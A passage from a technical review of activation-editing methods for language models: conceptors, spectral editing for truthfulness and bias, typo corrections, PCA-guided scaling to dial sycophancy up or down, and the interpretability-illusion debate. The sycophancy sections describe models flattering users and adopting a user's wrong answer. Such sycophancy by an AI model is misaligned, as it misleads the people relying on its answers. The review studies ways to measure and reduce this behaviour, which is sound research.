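| Sentiment | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Political leaning | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Depression | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

With 500 prompts the standard error is about 0.02, so the effect on sentiment is clear, while some of the other effects are close to zero. In the initial search over settings, which used only 50 prompts, conceptors on the smaller model had reached 0.70 to 0.82 at most layers. The drop from those earlier scores is probably due in part to picking the best of many noisy results.

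For their baselines, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues averaged the two ends instead of taking the usual difference between them. They added this average either directly or after subtracting the mean for random sentences. This treats the two ends equally, as the conceptor does, but it leaves open whether a conceptor works better than ordinary steering for making text more positive.

They report that conceptors kept answers much more fluent. They called a setting degenerate if its answers were on average more than twice as long as the unedited ones, usually because the model had started repeating itself. With conceptors, 13% of settings were degenerate, compared with 58% when they added the plain average and 30% when they first subtracted the mean for random sentences.

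The 13% applies to a gentler version of the edit, $(1-\beta)x + \beta C x$. With $\beta = 0.5$, this version halves the component of $x$ along any direction that $C$ would delete. Using $\beta C x$ alone gave degenerate text in 38% of settings, more than the better baseline did. It also steered more strongly, with a median win ratio for sentiment of 0.52 on the smaller model, against 0.40 for the gentler version. The best settings of the two versions were almost equal.

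The damage makes sense given how little the conceptor keeps. At an aperture of 10, the weights on the 2-billion-parameter model added up to between 196 and 198, out of a maximum of 200 for 200 training sentences. So the "soft" projection was almost a hard one, with weights close to 1 for nearly every direction spanned by the training sentences and 0 for every other direction.

The test of AND and NOT used 300 questions written for each pair of concepts. Each question had four answers: one matching both concepts, one matching only the first, one matching only the second, and one neutral. Combining abortion and LGBTQ rights with AND raised the probability of the answer matching both from 0.29 to 0.34. "Abortion and not LGBTQ rights" raised the probability of the abortion-only answer from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered that of the LGBTQ-only answer from 0.31 to 0.22.

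Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues conclude that AND needs concepts whose directions overlap, as these two do (0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1). But AND raised the matching answer slightly more for politics and sentiment, from 0.26 to 0.32, even though they overlap by only 0.19. That increase didn't make the model choose the answer more often, so the claim has some support, but not much. The evidence that NOT can separate related concepts is stronger.

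Conceptors did less well on sycophancy, where Chen and colleagues used one as a baseline and raised honesty by only 4 percentage points.

### Choosing directions by covariance

A conceptor keeps whatever varies most in its training examples, whether or not that has anything to do with the behaviour. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment*, choose directions by comparing three activations for each prompt:

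- $h$, for the prompt alone (the neutral activation);
- $h^+$, for the prompt followed by a good answer, such as a factual one;
- $h^-$, for the prompt followed by a bad answer, such as a made-up one.

All three come from the last token, at the output of a feed-forward layer. The method, known as SEA, averages the products of the neutral activations with the good and the bad ones:

$$\Omega^+ = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i\,(h_i^+)^\top, \qquad \Omega^- = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i\,(h_i^-)^\top$$

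These are *cross-covariance* matrices if the activations have a mean of zero, which Qiu and colleagues assume. A singular value decomposition of $\Omega^+$ finds the directions in $h$ that vary most closely with the good answers. SEA keeps the leading directions, up to a threshold such as 99% of the sum of the squared singular values. For $\Omega^-$, it discards the leading directions and keeps the rest. It then projects the activation onto each kept set and adds the results.

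An invented example shows how this differs from choosing by variance. Assume that both decompositions happen to find the same four directions.

| Direction | Variance of $h$ | Covariance with good answers | Covariance with bad answers | Conceptor weight, $\alpha = 1$ | SEA weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of the question | 9 | 8 | 8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Formatting | 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Linked to factual answers | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |
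| Linked to made-up answers | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The conceptor gives the last two directions the same weight because they have the same variance. SEA keeps the factual direction in both of its projections, so that direction counts twice, and it drops the other direction from both. The topic direction has the largest covariance with both kinds of answer because all three activations share a prompt. Only one projection keeps it, so it ends up unchanged.

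The edit depends on the difference between the two covariance matrices, so a large covariance with good answers isn't enough to make a direction stand out. If good and bad answers had the same covariance with $h$, the two projections would add up to roughly the original activation. LEACE also uses covariance, but with the label itself, so the topic of the answers matters only if it differs between the labelled groups.

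Finally, SEA rescales every coordinate to its original overall size across the text. This partly undoes the weights in the table, by an amount that depends on how each direction is spread over the coordinates.

### Small gains in truthfulness

Qiu and colleagues computed the directions from HaluEval, a collection of factual and hallucinated answers, and tested the edit on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Editing 21 layers of Llama-2-Chat-7B raised the share of questions on which the model assigned the highest probability to the best answer from 36.96% to 39.41%, or about 20 more questions. Another method, DoLa, did worse on this measure but scored 60.84 against the edit's 57.15 on one that compares the total probability of correct and incorrect answers.

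When the model wrote its own answers, the edit raised the share that were truthful from 47.4% to 50.7% and slightly lowered the share that were informative, from 69.4% to 68.1%. The share that were both truthful and informative barely changed, from 33.3% to 33.7%. Fine-tuning on the same kind of data brought that share to about 42%, so the edit's advantage is limited to the multiple-choice version.

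The gains were smaller still on five other models, at 0.1 to 0.8 points. All six models date from 2023 and 2024. Among the three sizes of Llama-2, the largest gained the least, so there is no sign that the method improves with scale.

Swapping the good and bad examples lowered the multiple-choice result to 35.13%, below the unedited model. This suggests that the directions are somewhat related to truthfulness, though random directions would have been a stronger control. Using only the projection from the good answers gave 26.56%, and using only the one from the bad answers gave 34.88%. This fits the example above, where each projection alone discards directions that the other keeps. Averaging the two projections without rescaling gave 35.86%, perhaps because it roughly halves the layer's output.

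### Social bias and a transformation that loses signs

To test social bias, Qiu and colleagues used BBQ, a set of questions about people from different groups, in a version where the text gives enough information to answer. The edit described so far hardly helped, changing accuracy by between −0.2 and 0.8 points on the six models. They thought the good and bad activations might not be linearly separable here, so they applied a nonlinear function to each coordinate, edited the transformed activations, and mapped the result back.

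One of these functions raised accuracy on Llama-2-Chat-7B from 43.0% to 56.2%. It also reduced the share of stereotyped answers to questions whose correct answer went against the stereotype, from 52.0% to 42.6%. Accuracy rose by 12.2 points on Llama-2-70B and by 1.1 points on Mistral-7B, which already scored 94.6%.

The function is $\phi(z) = \exp(-z^2/2s^2)$, where $s$ sets its width. It gives the same value for $z$ and $-z$, so no inverse can recover the sign. The printed "pseudo-inverse" is $-2s^2 \ln \phi$, which equals $z^2$, so a coordinate of −2 comes back as 4 even if the edit removes nothing. If the software follows the printed formula, it changes the activations drastically before the edit selects any directions. Applying the function and its pseudo-inverse without the edit would show how much of the improvement they cause.

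Two other functions, tanh and ELU, keep the sign. They raised accuracy by 5.0 and 3.6 points, but stereotyped answers stayed at about 52% and a second measure of bias got slightly worse. As accuracy rose, the model gave fewer "unknown" answers, which are always wrong in this version of BBQ.

The linear edits also had small side effects, changing results on five tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics by at most 0.7 points. The version with the large effect on BBQ lowered all five scores, most of all on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, where the score fell from 22.8 to 14.9. It also reduced the preference for stereotypes on CrowS-Pairs from 64.2% to 58.0%. That drop is hard to attribute entirely to reduced bias, because the edit damaged the model and, as with StereoSet, a model that chooses at random would score 50%.

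### Correcting for typos along one component

Some edits are meant to keep a model's behaviour the same when its input changes. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, study small changes to a prompt that a human reader would ignore, such as typos, stray markup and invisible characters. They don't test full paraphrases. These small changes can cut accuracy sharply. The resulting shifts in the activations don't average out to zero, which leaves a predictable shift that can be subtracted.

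For models that generate text, they record the last token's activation for clean and altered versions of the same prompts and use the differences to find a principal component along which the alterations shift it most consistently. (The detailed description leaves it unclear whether the PCA runs on the differences or on activations with the mean difference subtracted.) A linear regression then predicts the correction from the activation. If $z$ holds the activation's coordinates along all the components, the edit is

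$$z_1' = z_1 + \theta(z)$$

and the other coordinates stay the same. With $\theta(z) = -0.5\,z_1$, this would be ordinary reweighting with a weight of 0.5, and with a constant $\theta$ it would be a steering vector. The regression can also use the other coordinates, so two activations with the same $z_1$ can get different corrections.

Zhou and colleagues ran a small experiment on Qwen-3-8B with 275 examples from each of four tasks, 100 for fitting the correction and 175 for testing it. The table shows how much of the lost performance came back when they edited different layers. A negative figure means the edit reduced performance further.

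| | Natural Questions | GSM8K | TriviaQA | XSum (summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost to text changes | 9.5 | 34.3 | 35.9 | 8.9 |
| Recovered, layer 0 | 104.5% | 63.3% | 87.5% | 123.1% |
| Recovered, layer 8 | 105.5% | 68.8% | 83.4% | 111.8% |
| Recovered, layer 16 | 79.6% | 59.4% | 58.4% | 56.0% |
| Recovered, layer 32 | −31.4% | −79.5% | −33.7% | −125.9% |

On GSM8K, editing layer 8 regained about 24 of the 34 lost points, a large gain for a change to one coordinate. Editing layer 32 lowered the score by another 27 points. Figures above 100% mean that the edited model did better on altered prompts than the unedited model did on clean ones. The excess is only half a point for Natural Questions but about 2 points for summaries at layer 0, so the correction may also improve summaries in some way unrelated to typos.

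The results don't include clean prompts, where the correction could do harm. If typos usually move a coordinate from 3 to 5, subtracting 2 repairs the altered prompt, but it also moves the clean one from 3 to 1 unless the regression can tell them apart. Zhou and colleagues applied a related correction to the models' output scores in classification tasks. On prompts with typos and similar changes, it recovered on average half to two thirds of the lost accuracy, but it lowered accuracy on clean prompts by 16% on Llama-3.1-8B, 13% on Olmo-3-7B and 1% on Qwen-3-8B.

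## Scaling a subspace to raise or lower sycophancy

PCA-guided Activation Scaling (PAS), which Chen and colleagues published in August 2026, edits language models with a single parameter, β. To make a chatbot more or less sycophantic, it scales 100 or 150 difference components by one amount and the rest of the residual stream by another.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), sycophancy includes flattering users as well as agreeing with them. The paper traces most sycophancy to stages of training before models learn from human preferences, although researchers usually blame that later stage. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" to multiple-choice questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven models with roughly 7 billion parameters each then picked that option 63.7% of the time on average. Users' claims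 of expertise made almost no difference to how often the models agreed.

Chen and colleagues want to be able to raise or lower sycophancy, because a chatbot that always disagrees with its users will do so even when they are right. Two blog posts from 2023 had already used steering vectors in both directions, although Chen and colleagues believe PAS is the first method to treat sycophancy this way. *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* raised and lowered a model's score on TruthfulQA with one vector, and *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering* made Llama-2-7b-chat more sycophantic but less accurate.

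### Pairs that end in the same tokens

The components come from 200 questions in MMLU. For each question, the model first answers without hearing an opinion, and a different option then becomes the user's choice. Two prompts follow:

- In the sycophantic prompt, the user's option is in position A, and the user says "I think the answer is (A)".
- In the honest prompt, the model's own answer is in position A, and the user names the letter of the other option, such as B.

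Both prompts end with "Answer: (A)", so the answer letter cannot explain a difference between their activations. But the user's letter matches the answer in every sycophantic prompt and never in an honest one, so a head that only detects repeated letters could still distinguish them.

Chen and colleagues record the residual stream at the token just before the final closing parenthesis, subtract the honest activation from the sycophantic one, centre the 200 differences and keep the leading principal components. For each combination of layer and number of components, they calculate the share of an activation's squared distance from the centre that lies in the subspace spanned by those components. They choose the combination for which this share best separates honest prompts from sycophantic ones. The AUC in the table is the probability that a random honest prompt has a larger share than a random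 sycophantic one.

| Model | Layer | Components | Share, sycophantic | Share, honest | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25 of 28 | 100 | 46% | 54% | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 of 32 | 100 | 57% | 61% | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 of 42 | 150 | 55% | 59% | 0.83 |

These AUCs are probably somewhat too high, because they come from the same 200 pairs that define the components. A high AUC also may not mean that steering will work well. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the two groups of activations were and how well steering worked. In Qwen, 100 components separate the pairs almost as well at layer 23 as at layer 25 (0.89 against 0.94), but when Chen and colleagues edited layer 23 instead, on two of the three datasets honesty rose and then fell as β increased.

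Llama's subspace has only 100 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions but accounts for more than half of the activations' squared length, even for sycophantic prompts. It must include some of the directions that dominate Llama's activations in general.

### Two weights from one dial

If the rows of $\Phi$ are the chosen components and $\mu$ is the mean difference, the edit is

$$x' = \mu + \beta^2\,\Phi^\top\Phi\,(x-\mu) + \beta\,(I - \Phi^\top\Phi)(x-\mu)$$

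In the reweighting formula, PAS gives every component in the subspace a weight of β² and every other direction a weight of β. The weights are 0.25 and 0.5 at β = 0.5, and 3.24 and 1.8 at β = 1.8. At β = 1, nothing changes. This is equivalent to scaling the subspace by β and then scaling the whole activation by β. PAS applies both edits at every token.

### Results on three datasets

Chen and colleagues tested six values of β from 0.5 to 1.8 on three datasets. NLPClaim contains claims about language tasks, such as whether two questions are duplicates. Feedback comes from an earlier sycophancy benchmark, and MATH contains mathematics problems. An answer counts as sycophantic if it matches the user's suggestion and honest if it matches the unbiased option.

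Their main measure is the Spearman rank correlation between β and the honesty rate. It is +1 if honesty rises with each increase in β. With six settings, swapping two neighbouring ranks lowers it to 0.94. The other columns give the largest change from the unedited model, in percentage points. All figures are averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | Rank correlation | Honesty up | Sycophancy down | Honesty down | Sycophancy up |
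|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAS | +0.92 | 13.5 | 15.4 | 18.0 | 14.5 |
| Examples in the prompt | +0.46 | 11.7 | 13.4 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| Steering vector | −0.12 | 8.2 | 13.2 | 15.5 | 11.4 |
| Conceptor | −0.23 | 4.0 | 9.6 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| Angular steering | −0.29 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 11.8 | 13.2 |

PAS has the largest average shift in every direction, and its rank correlation is far above what random orderings would produce. It raises honesty by only 1.8 points more than putting worked examples in the prompt does. Judging from the published percentages, the test sets are small, with about 44 to 116 questions, so a single answer on MATH can change Llama's rate by 2.3 points.

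Comparing rank correlations is less fair to the baselines. A positive multiplier on the steering vector pushes *towards* sycophancy, so a perfect steering vector would have scored −1. The actual vector scored −0.12, which is very weak but has the intended sign. Chen and colleagues still count it among the methods whose effect often reverses.

Angular steering rotates the activation towards or away from the sycophancy direction. The tested angles ranged from −90° to +150°. The component along that direction is proportional to the cosine of the angle, which rises until 0° and then falls, so a steady trend over this range would be unexpected even if the method worked perfectly. Examples in the prompt have no natural order, because some show the model resisting a user who is wrong and others show it agreeing with one who is right, and either kind could make it more honest.

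The steering vector's range of strengths also matters. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that people usually tune strength ad hoc, and that too little has no effect while too much damages the model. At the strongest positive setting, Gemma's answers on Feedback were 0.9% honest and 45.0% sycophantic, so more than half were neither. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) got a much steadier response from an ordinary steering vector on Llama-3-8B, with sycophantic agreement falling as the strength rose from 0 to 2 and the output breaking down only at 4. Buchan edited layer 8 and found that editing layer 24 had almost no effect, so a steering vector may need an earlier layer than PAS does.

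### Steady control as a criterion

A steady trend is a sensible requirement because a control that sometimes works backwards is hard to use. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) had already included this requirement, under the name "intuitiveness", and also required that the edit reduce sycophancy while preserving factual accuracy.

Rank correlation ignores the size of the effect. Honesty rates of 50.0%, 50.1% and 50.2% score +1, and so do rates of 10%, 11% and 90%. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the slope of a fitted line, which reflects size, and also counts how many examples move the wrong way. A slope summarises the effect well only if the response is roughly proportional to the strength, and the responses in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) were not. For PAS, the share of questions that move the wrong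 way would be especially useful, because an average can rise steadily while many answers get worse.

A higher honesty rate also doesn't mean the model reasons better. One MATH problem asks for the probability of drawing three consecutive cards of the same suit. The correct answer is 12/5,525, but the user suggests 12/5,523. Qwen wrongly counts 40 suitable hands at both β = 0.8 and β = 1.2 and gets 2/1,105, which matches neither option. At 0.8 it calls the user's option the closest match, and at 1.2 it picks the correct one.

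### Small changes to the exponents

Chen and colleagues tried other exponents and scaled each part on its own. The third column, calculated from the first two, shows how much the edit scales the subspace relative to the rest.

| Weight on the subspace | Weight on the rest | Ratio | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| β² (PAS) | β | β | +0.92 |
| β^1.5 | β^0.5 | β | +0.48 |
| β^1.5 | β | β^0.5 | +0.32 |
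| β^2.5 | β | β^1.5 | +0.14 |
| β^2.5 | β^0.5 | β² | −0.03 |
| β² ("only PCA") | 1 | β² | −0.21 |
| 1 ("only residual") | β | 1/β | +0.18 |

The last two rows assume that the other part stayed unchanged, although the paper's wording suggests that it was deleted. In the "only residual" test, Llama's rates on NLPClaim were identical to the unedited model's at four of the five settings, which would be very unlikely if the edit had deleted more than half of the squared length of the model's activations.

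Scaling only the subspace produced large shifts, but many occurred because scaling broke the model. At β = 1.8, none of Llama's answers on NLPClaim or Feedback were honest or sycophantic. Using a less suitable layer or number of components also weakened the trend, to +0.18 and +0.09.

Chen and colleagues conclude that every part of the design is essential, but the sensitivity to the exponent is suspicious. PAS uses an exponent of 2, and its nine correlations average +0.92. Two versions with exponents on either side of this also scale the rest by β, but their correlations are only +0.32 and +0.14. On NLPClaim with Qwen, both make the model *less* honest as β rises, with correlations of −0.97 and −0.88 when computed from the published rates. PAS must have a correlation of at least about +0.2 there, because none of its other eight can exceed +1. An exponent of 2 must therefore reverse a trend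 that appears at both 1.5 and 2.5.

A smooth edit could do that, but it would be unusual. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they chose the exponents. If they compared several on these test questions, some of the advantage could be luck. A test on new questions with the exponents fixed in advance would show whether it was.

### Open-ended answers

The same edit was also tested on two other kinds of question, without recomputing the components. OpinionQA consists of survey questions posed after the user has stated a view. ELEPHANT contains personal stories whose narrators claim to be innocent but are at fault. GPT-4o labelled the free-form answers honest, sycophantic or unclear. The honesty rates in the table exclude the unclear answers.

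| Test | Model | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.8 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Gemma | 66.7% | 88.2% | 88.9% | +0.93 |
| OpinionQA | Qwen | 57.9% | 75.0% | 87.0% | +1.00 |
| OpinionQA | Llama | 52.6% | 50.0% | 60.0% | +0.77 |
| ELEPHANT | Gemma | 39.1% | 48.1% | 53.6% | +0.99 |
| ELEPHANT | Qwen | 75.0% | 80.0% | 100% | +0.93 |
| ELEPHANT | Llama | 22.2% | 30.0% | 41.7% | +0.99 |

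The average correlation is +0.94, which is encouraging given how different these tasks are from multiple-choice questions. But each test has only 30 examples, and Chen and colleagues describe the results as indicative. Llama's overall rise on OpinionQA is about two answers. On ELEPHANT the narrator is always at fault, so a model that blamed everyone would also score 100%.

### How could the edit favour honesty?

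The edit ignores the components' signs, so one cannot aim it toward honesty as one can with a steering vector. Chen and colleagues report an observed effect but propose no mechanism.

Centring removes the usual steering vector from the differences, which makes a simple explanation harder. Much of the remaining variation probably reflects the question's subject and the text of the options. The components may still overlap with the steering vector if the size of the shift along it varies between pairs.

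However, the edit may bring a steering vector back in, because its centre is the mean *difference* instead of the mean activation, $m$. If $W$ is the matrix that applies the two weights, the edit is equivalent to

$$x' = m + W(x-m) + (W-I)(m-\mu)$$

The first two terms are ordinary reweighting around the mean activation. The last term is the same for every input, so it acts as a steering vector whose strength depends on β.

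Suppose honest activations have a coordinate of 12 along some component and sycophantic ones have 8. At β = 1.2, the weight is 1.44. With the centre at 10, the coordinates become 12.9 and 7.1, so the groups move apart in opposite directions. With the centre at 0, the coordinates become 17.3 and 11.5, so both groups move in the honest direction, and the sycophantic group ends up about where the honest group started. If the honest group had the lower coordinate, the same edit would push both groups towards sycophancy. Using $m$ as the centre would test whether this shift matters.

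Another possible explanation, though at most a partial one, is the share of an activation's squared length that lies in the subspace. In the first table, this share is larger for honest prompts than for sycophantic ones, and raising β increases it for any activation. On Qwen, β = 1.2 would raise the average sycophantic share from 46% to about 55%, close to the honest average of 54%. But the version with exponents of 1.5 and 0.5 changes the share by exactly the same amount, and its rank correlation is only +0.48.

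### The balance with later layers

Those two versions differ only in how much they scale the whole activation, but this alone can change behaviour. Each later layer normalises the stream before reading it, so if the stream becomes 1.8 times as long, the next layer reads nearly the same input and adds nearly the same vector to a longer stream. A contribution that was a fifth as long as the stream is now only a ninth as long. At β = 0.5, it would be two fifths as long. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) describes the same effect in unedited models, where the stream grows with depth and its direction becomes harder for later layers to change.

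Raising β therefore weakens the later layers, and lowering it does the opposite. Two or three layers come after the point of the edit in Qwen, six or seven in Llama, and about half the network in Gemma.

This could explain the direction of the effect if later layers favour the user's answer. Wang and colleagues measured Llama-3.1-8B's preferences at each layer and found that the user's wrong answer became the preferred one at around layers 16 to 19. The activations with and without the user's opinion then diverged sharply in the last layers. If those layers strengthen the user's answer further, scaling them down would make the model more honest, whichever subspace the edit used. But the preference was already present by layer 25, and their experiments don't isolate what the remaining layers add.

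Later layers could also matter because each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one added. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found this in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. Lengthening the stream would make the next layer's correction relatively weaker. The reversal is strongest in the first two thirds of the network, so it seems more relevant to the edit in Gemma than to those in Llama and Qwen.

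Two controls would help to separate these explanations, and the paper's appendix has neither:

- Scale the whole activation by β, with no special treatment for the subspace. If honesty still rises steadily, the components are not needed.
- Keep the weights β² and β but use a random subspace of the same size. If this works as well, the effect does not depend on components from sycophancy pairs.

For the second control, a random set of 100 directions would hold only about 2.4% of the squared length of Llama's activations, so the edit would be almost the same as scaling everything by β. The leading components of ordinary activations would be a better comparison because they also hold a large share of the squared length. The equivalent control is easier for steering vectors. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), for example, compares its sycophancy vectors with ten random ones at the same strength.

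The existing ablations suggest that overall scale matters. The two versions with the same ratio are evidence of this, and so is the "only residual" edit, which makes the subspace *less* prominent as β rises but has a slightly positive correlation rather than a negative one. The conceptor baseline, which leaves the rest of the activation unscaled, does about as badly as scaling only the subspace. This evidence is weak because small changes to the exponents have such erratic effects, but it makes uniform scaling the first control to run.

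### What the components promote

To see what the subspace encodes, Chen and colleagues multiplied each of the top ten components, and its negative, by the matrix that turns a model's final vector into token scores. They then listed the highest-scoring tokens.

| Model | Positive ends | Negative ends |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | "legitimate", "arguably", "systematic", "sunny", "breezy" | "MockMvc", "RegressionTest", "discouraging", "toxicity" |
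| Llama | "reasoning", "rationale", "formally", "everything" | ".DropDown", ".Currency", "alone", "only" |
| Qwen | "explain", "fact", "false", "only", "alone" | "indeed", "truly", "correct", "sure", "seems" |

They describe the positive ends as analytical and the negative ends as a mixture of agreement and programming terms, but the agreement words appear only for Qwen. The sign of each component is arbitrary, so grouping the ends by sign is arbitrary too. "Only" and "alone" are on the positive side for Qwen and the negative side for Llama. The edit also scales both ends of a component equally, so it would not favour either end of a component with "fact" at one end and "sure" at the other.

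Chen and colleagues think that the programming terms are noise and that scaling the rest of the activation compensates for that noise. But the rest is perpendicular to the subspace, so scaling it only changes the relative sizes of the two parts and cannot remove anything from the subspace.

### Users who are right

None of these tests measures how the edited model responds when the user is right, even though Chen and colleagues give over-correction as their reason for wanting to adjust sycophancy in both directions. MATH was meant to check that the edit preserves mathematical ability, but the questions in that test also include a user's suggestion, so they don't show how well the edited model solves problems without one.

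Buchan tested a steering vector for reducing sycophancy on 25 topics. For each topic, the user stated one position and, in a separate conversation, the opposite one. On some topics the unedited model agreed with both, for example that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. The steering vector cut agreement on these topics by 89%, but it also cut agreement with correct statements of fact, such as that the Earth is round, by about 20%. The two kinds of agreement were distinguishable in the model's activations, but the steering vector overlapped equally with both.

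## How such edits are tested and how principal components compare with other directions

Most of the edits described so far rest on the inference that if changing activations along a direction changes the behaviour, the model uses that direction to produce it. This inference can be wrong. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example with only three hidden units, where an edit along a direction the network does not use works perfectly.

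### An edit that works through an unused direction

The network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values and combines them with the weights 0, 2 and 1:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The output always equals the input, but only the unit $h_3$ passes the input to the output. $h_1$ also copies the input, but its weight is 0, so it is *disconnected* from the output. Changing $h_2$ would affect the output, but $h_2$ is *dormant* because it is 0 for every input.

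Makelov and colleagues test directions with *activation patching*, which runs a network on one input while replacing part of its activation with the value from another input. Patching $h_3$ from input 5 into a run on input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected.

Patching along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which does not involve $h_3$, has the same effect. The two activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Their difference along $v$ is (2, 2, 0), so the patched activation is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching either the disconnected unit or the dormant unit alone would not change the output, because the disconnected unit has no effect on the output and the dormant unit has the same value for both inputs.

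Reweighting can fail in the same way. The activation $(x, 0, x)$ has the part $(x/2, x/2, 0)$ along $v$. Multiplying that part by $\lambda$ changes the output from $x$ to $\lambda x$, exactly as reweighting $h_3$ would. Setting $\lambda = 0$ makes the output 0 for every input, so an ablation test would make the network appear to depend entirely on $v$.

PCA would not have chosen $v$, because all the variation in this network lies along (1, 0, 1). More generally, let $v$ be a principal component with standard deviation $\sigma_v$ and let $d$ be any unit direction with standard deviation $\sigma_d$. Since $\Sigma v = \sigma_v^2 v$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix,

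$$|v \cdot d| = \frac{|v^\top \Sigma\, d|}{\sigma_v^2} \le \frac{\sigma_d}{\sigma_v}$$

A dormant direction $d$ has almost no variance, so a leading component can contain very little of it. If $d$ has 1% of the component's variance, the cosine between them is at most 0.1. The same bound limits how much difference components can contain of directions that hardly vary between the members of a pair. The bound is less useful for components with low variance, or when someone computes the components on one kind of input and edits another. It also doesn't show that the model uses a component, since a component with high variance may be disconnected.

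### The check on a real language model

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Like Franco and colleagues, they used sentences about Mary and John in which the model should give the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward part of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seems to contribute almost nothing.

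They used *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to find directions that carry the position. DAS adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the answer as intended. They ran it separately on the hidden activations of that feed-forward layer and on the residual stream just after that layer.

The layer's output matrix turns 3,072 hidden numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation cannot affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the learned direction that lies in those dimensions and patched along the rest. If the effect survives, the direction probably does not depend on the trick in the toy network. In the residual stream, every direction is connected to at least one later part of the model, so they instead removed the part of the direction that the three main name-copying heads cannot read.

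The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds, and how often the patch flipped the answer. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| Patch | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Feed-forward layer: disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
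| Feed-forward layer: whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The three patches gave consistent results in the residual stream but not in the feed-forward layer. In the feed-forward layer, patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the correct answer, even though that activation includes the learned direction.

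Makelov and colleagues also replaced the feed-forward layer's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This result is probably their best evidence, because a random layer cannot have learned anything about names.

The problem also appeared with facts. In GPT-2 XL, patching along one learned direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when the disconnected part of that direction was removed. Makelov and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding about ROME, a method that changes a fact by slightly altering the weights of one feed-forward layer. ROME works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where a model stores a fact.

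### The reply and the remaining dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They object that $h_3$, the unit that really carries the signal in the toy network, would also fail the check.

Their calculation removes the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1), which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so 20% of the effect remains. By the same calculation, the misleading direction $v$ keeps 40% of its effect, so it would score higher on this check than the true direction.

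This result depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before patching. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would increase the loss, but in this network it removes the loss. The rescaled vector is $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, and patching along it adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), which raises the output by 4, from 1 to 5. The misleading direction also passes the check, because the output depends on only one direction and both vectors end up pointing along it. The toy network is therefore too small to test the check, with or without rescaling.

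Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that activations naturally vary in directions the next matrix ignores, so a faithful description of that variation will include some of them. This is right, but a direction that includes them can still pass the check. If the direction is the actual difference between two activations, the stretched version changes the layer's output exactly as much as the full direction does, however much of the full direction the next matrix ignores. The direction that DAS found in the feed-forward layer failed the check, so something else must explain its effect.

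They also question the size of that effect. Flipping 4.2% of answers looks to them like a failure to find anything, given that the model normally gets 91.6% right. They add that log-odds can mislead, since a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50%. But GPT-2 Small favours the correct name much more strongly than that, with average odds of about 33 to 1. Reducing the log-odds by 46.7% would lower those odds to roughly 6 to 1, a real change even if the answer usually stays the same.

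Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so training may have found a direction that only produces one particular answer. Wu and colleagues would train each direction on many facts and test it on others.

The two groups largely agree on the measurements for names. When Wu and colleagues repeated that experiment, the learned direction flipped the answer in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward layer. They disagree about how to interpret the feed-forward result. The layer might contain two subspaces that both carry the position and normally cancel each other out, and Wu and colleagues would consider that a discovery about the network. Makelov and colleagues think this is possible but implausible, because by their argument such a direction should exist in nearly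 every feed-forward layer between two parts that communicate.

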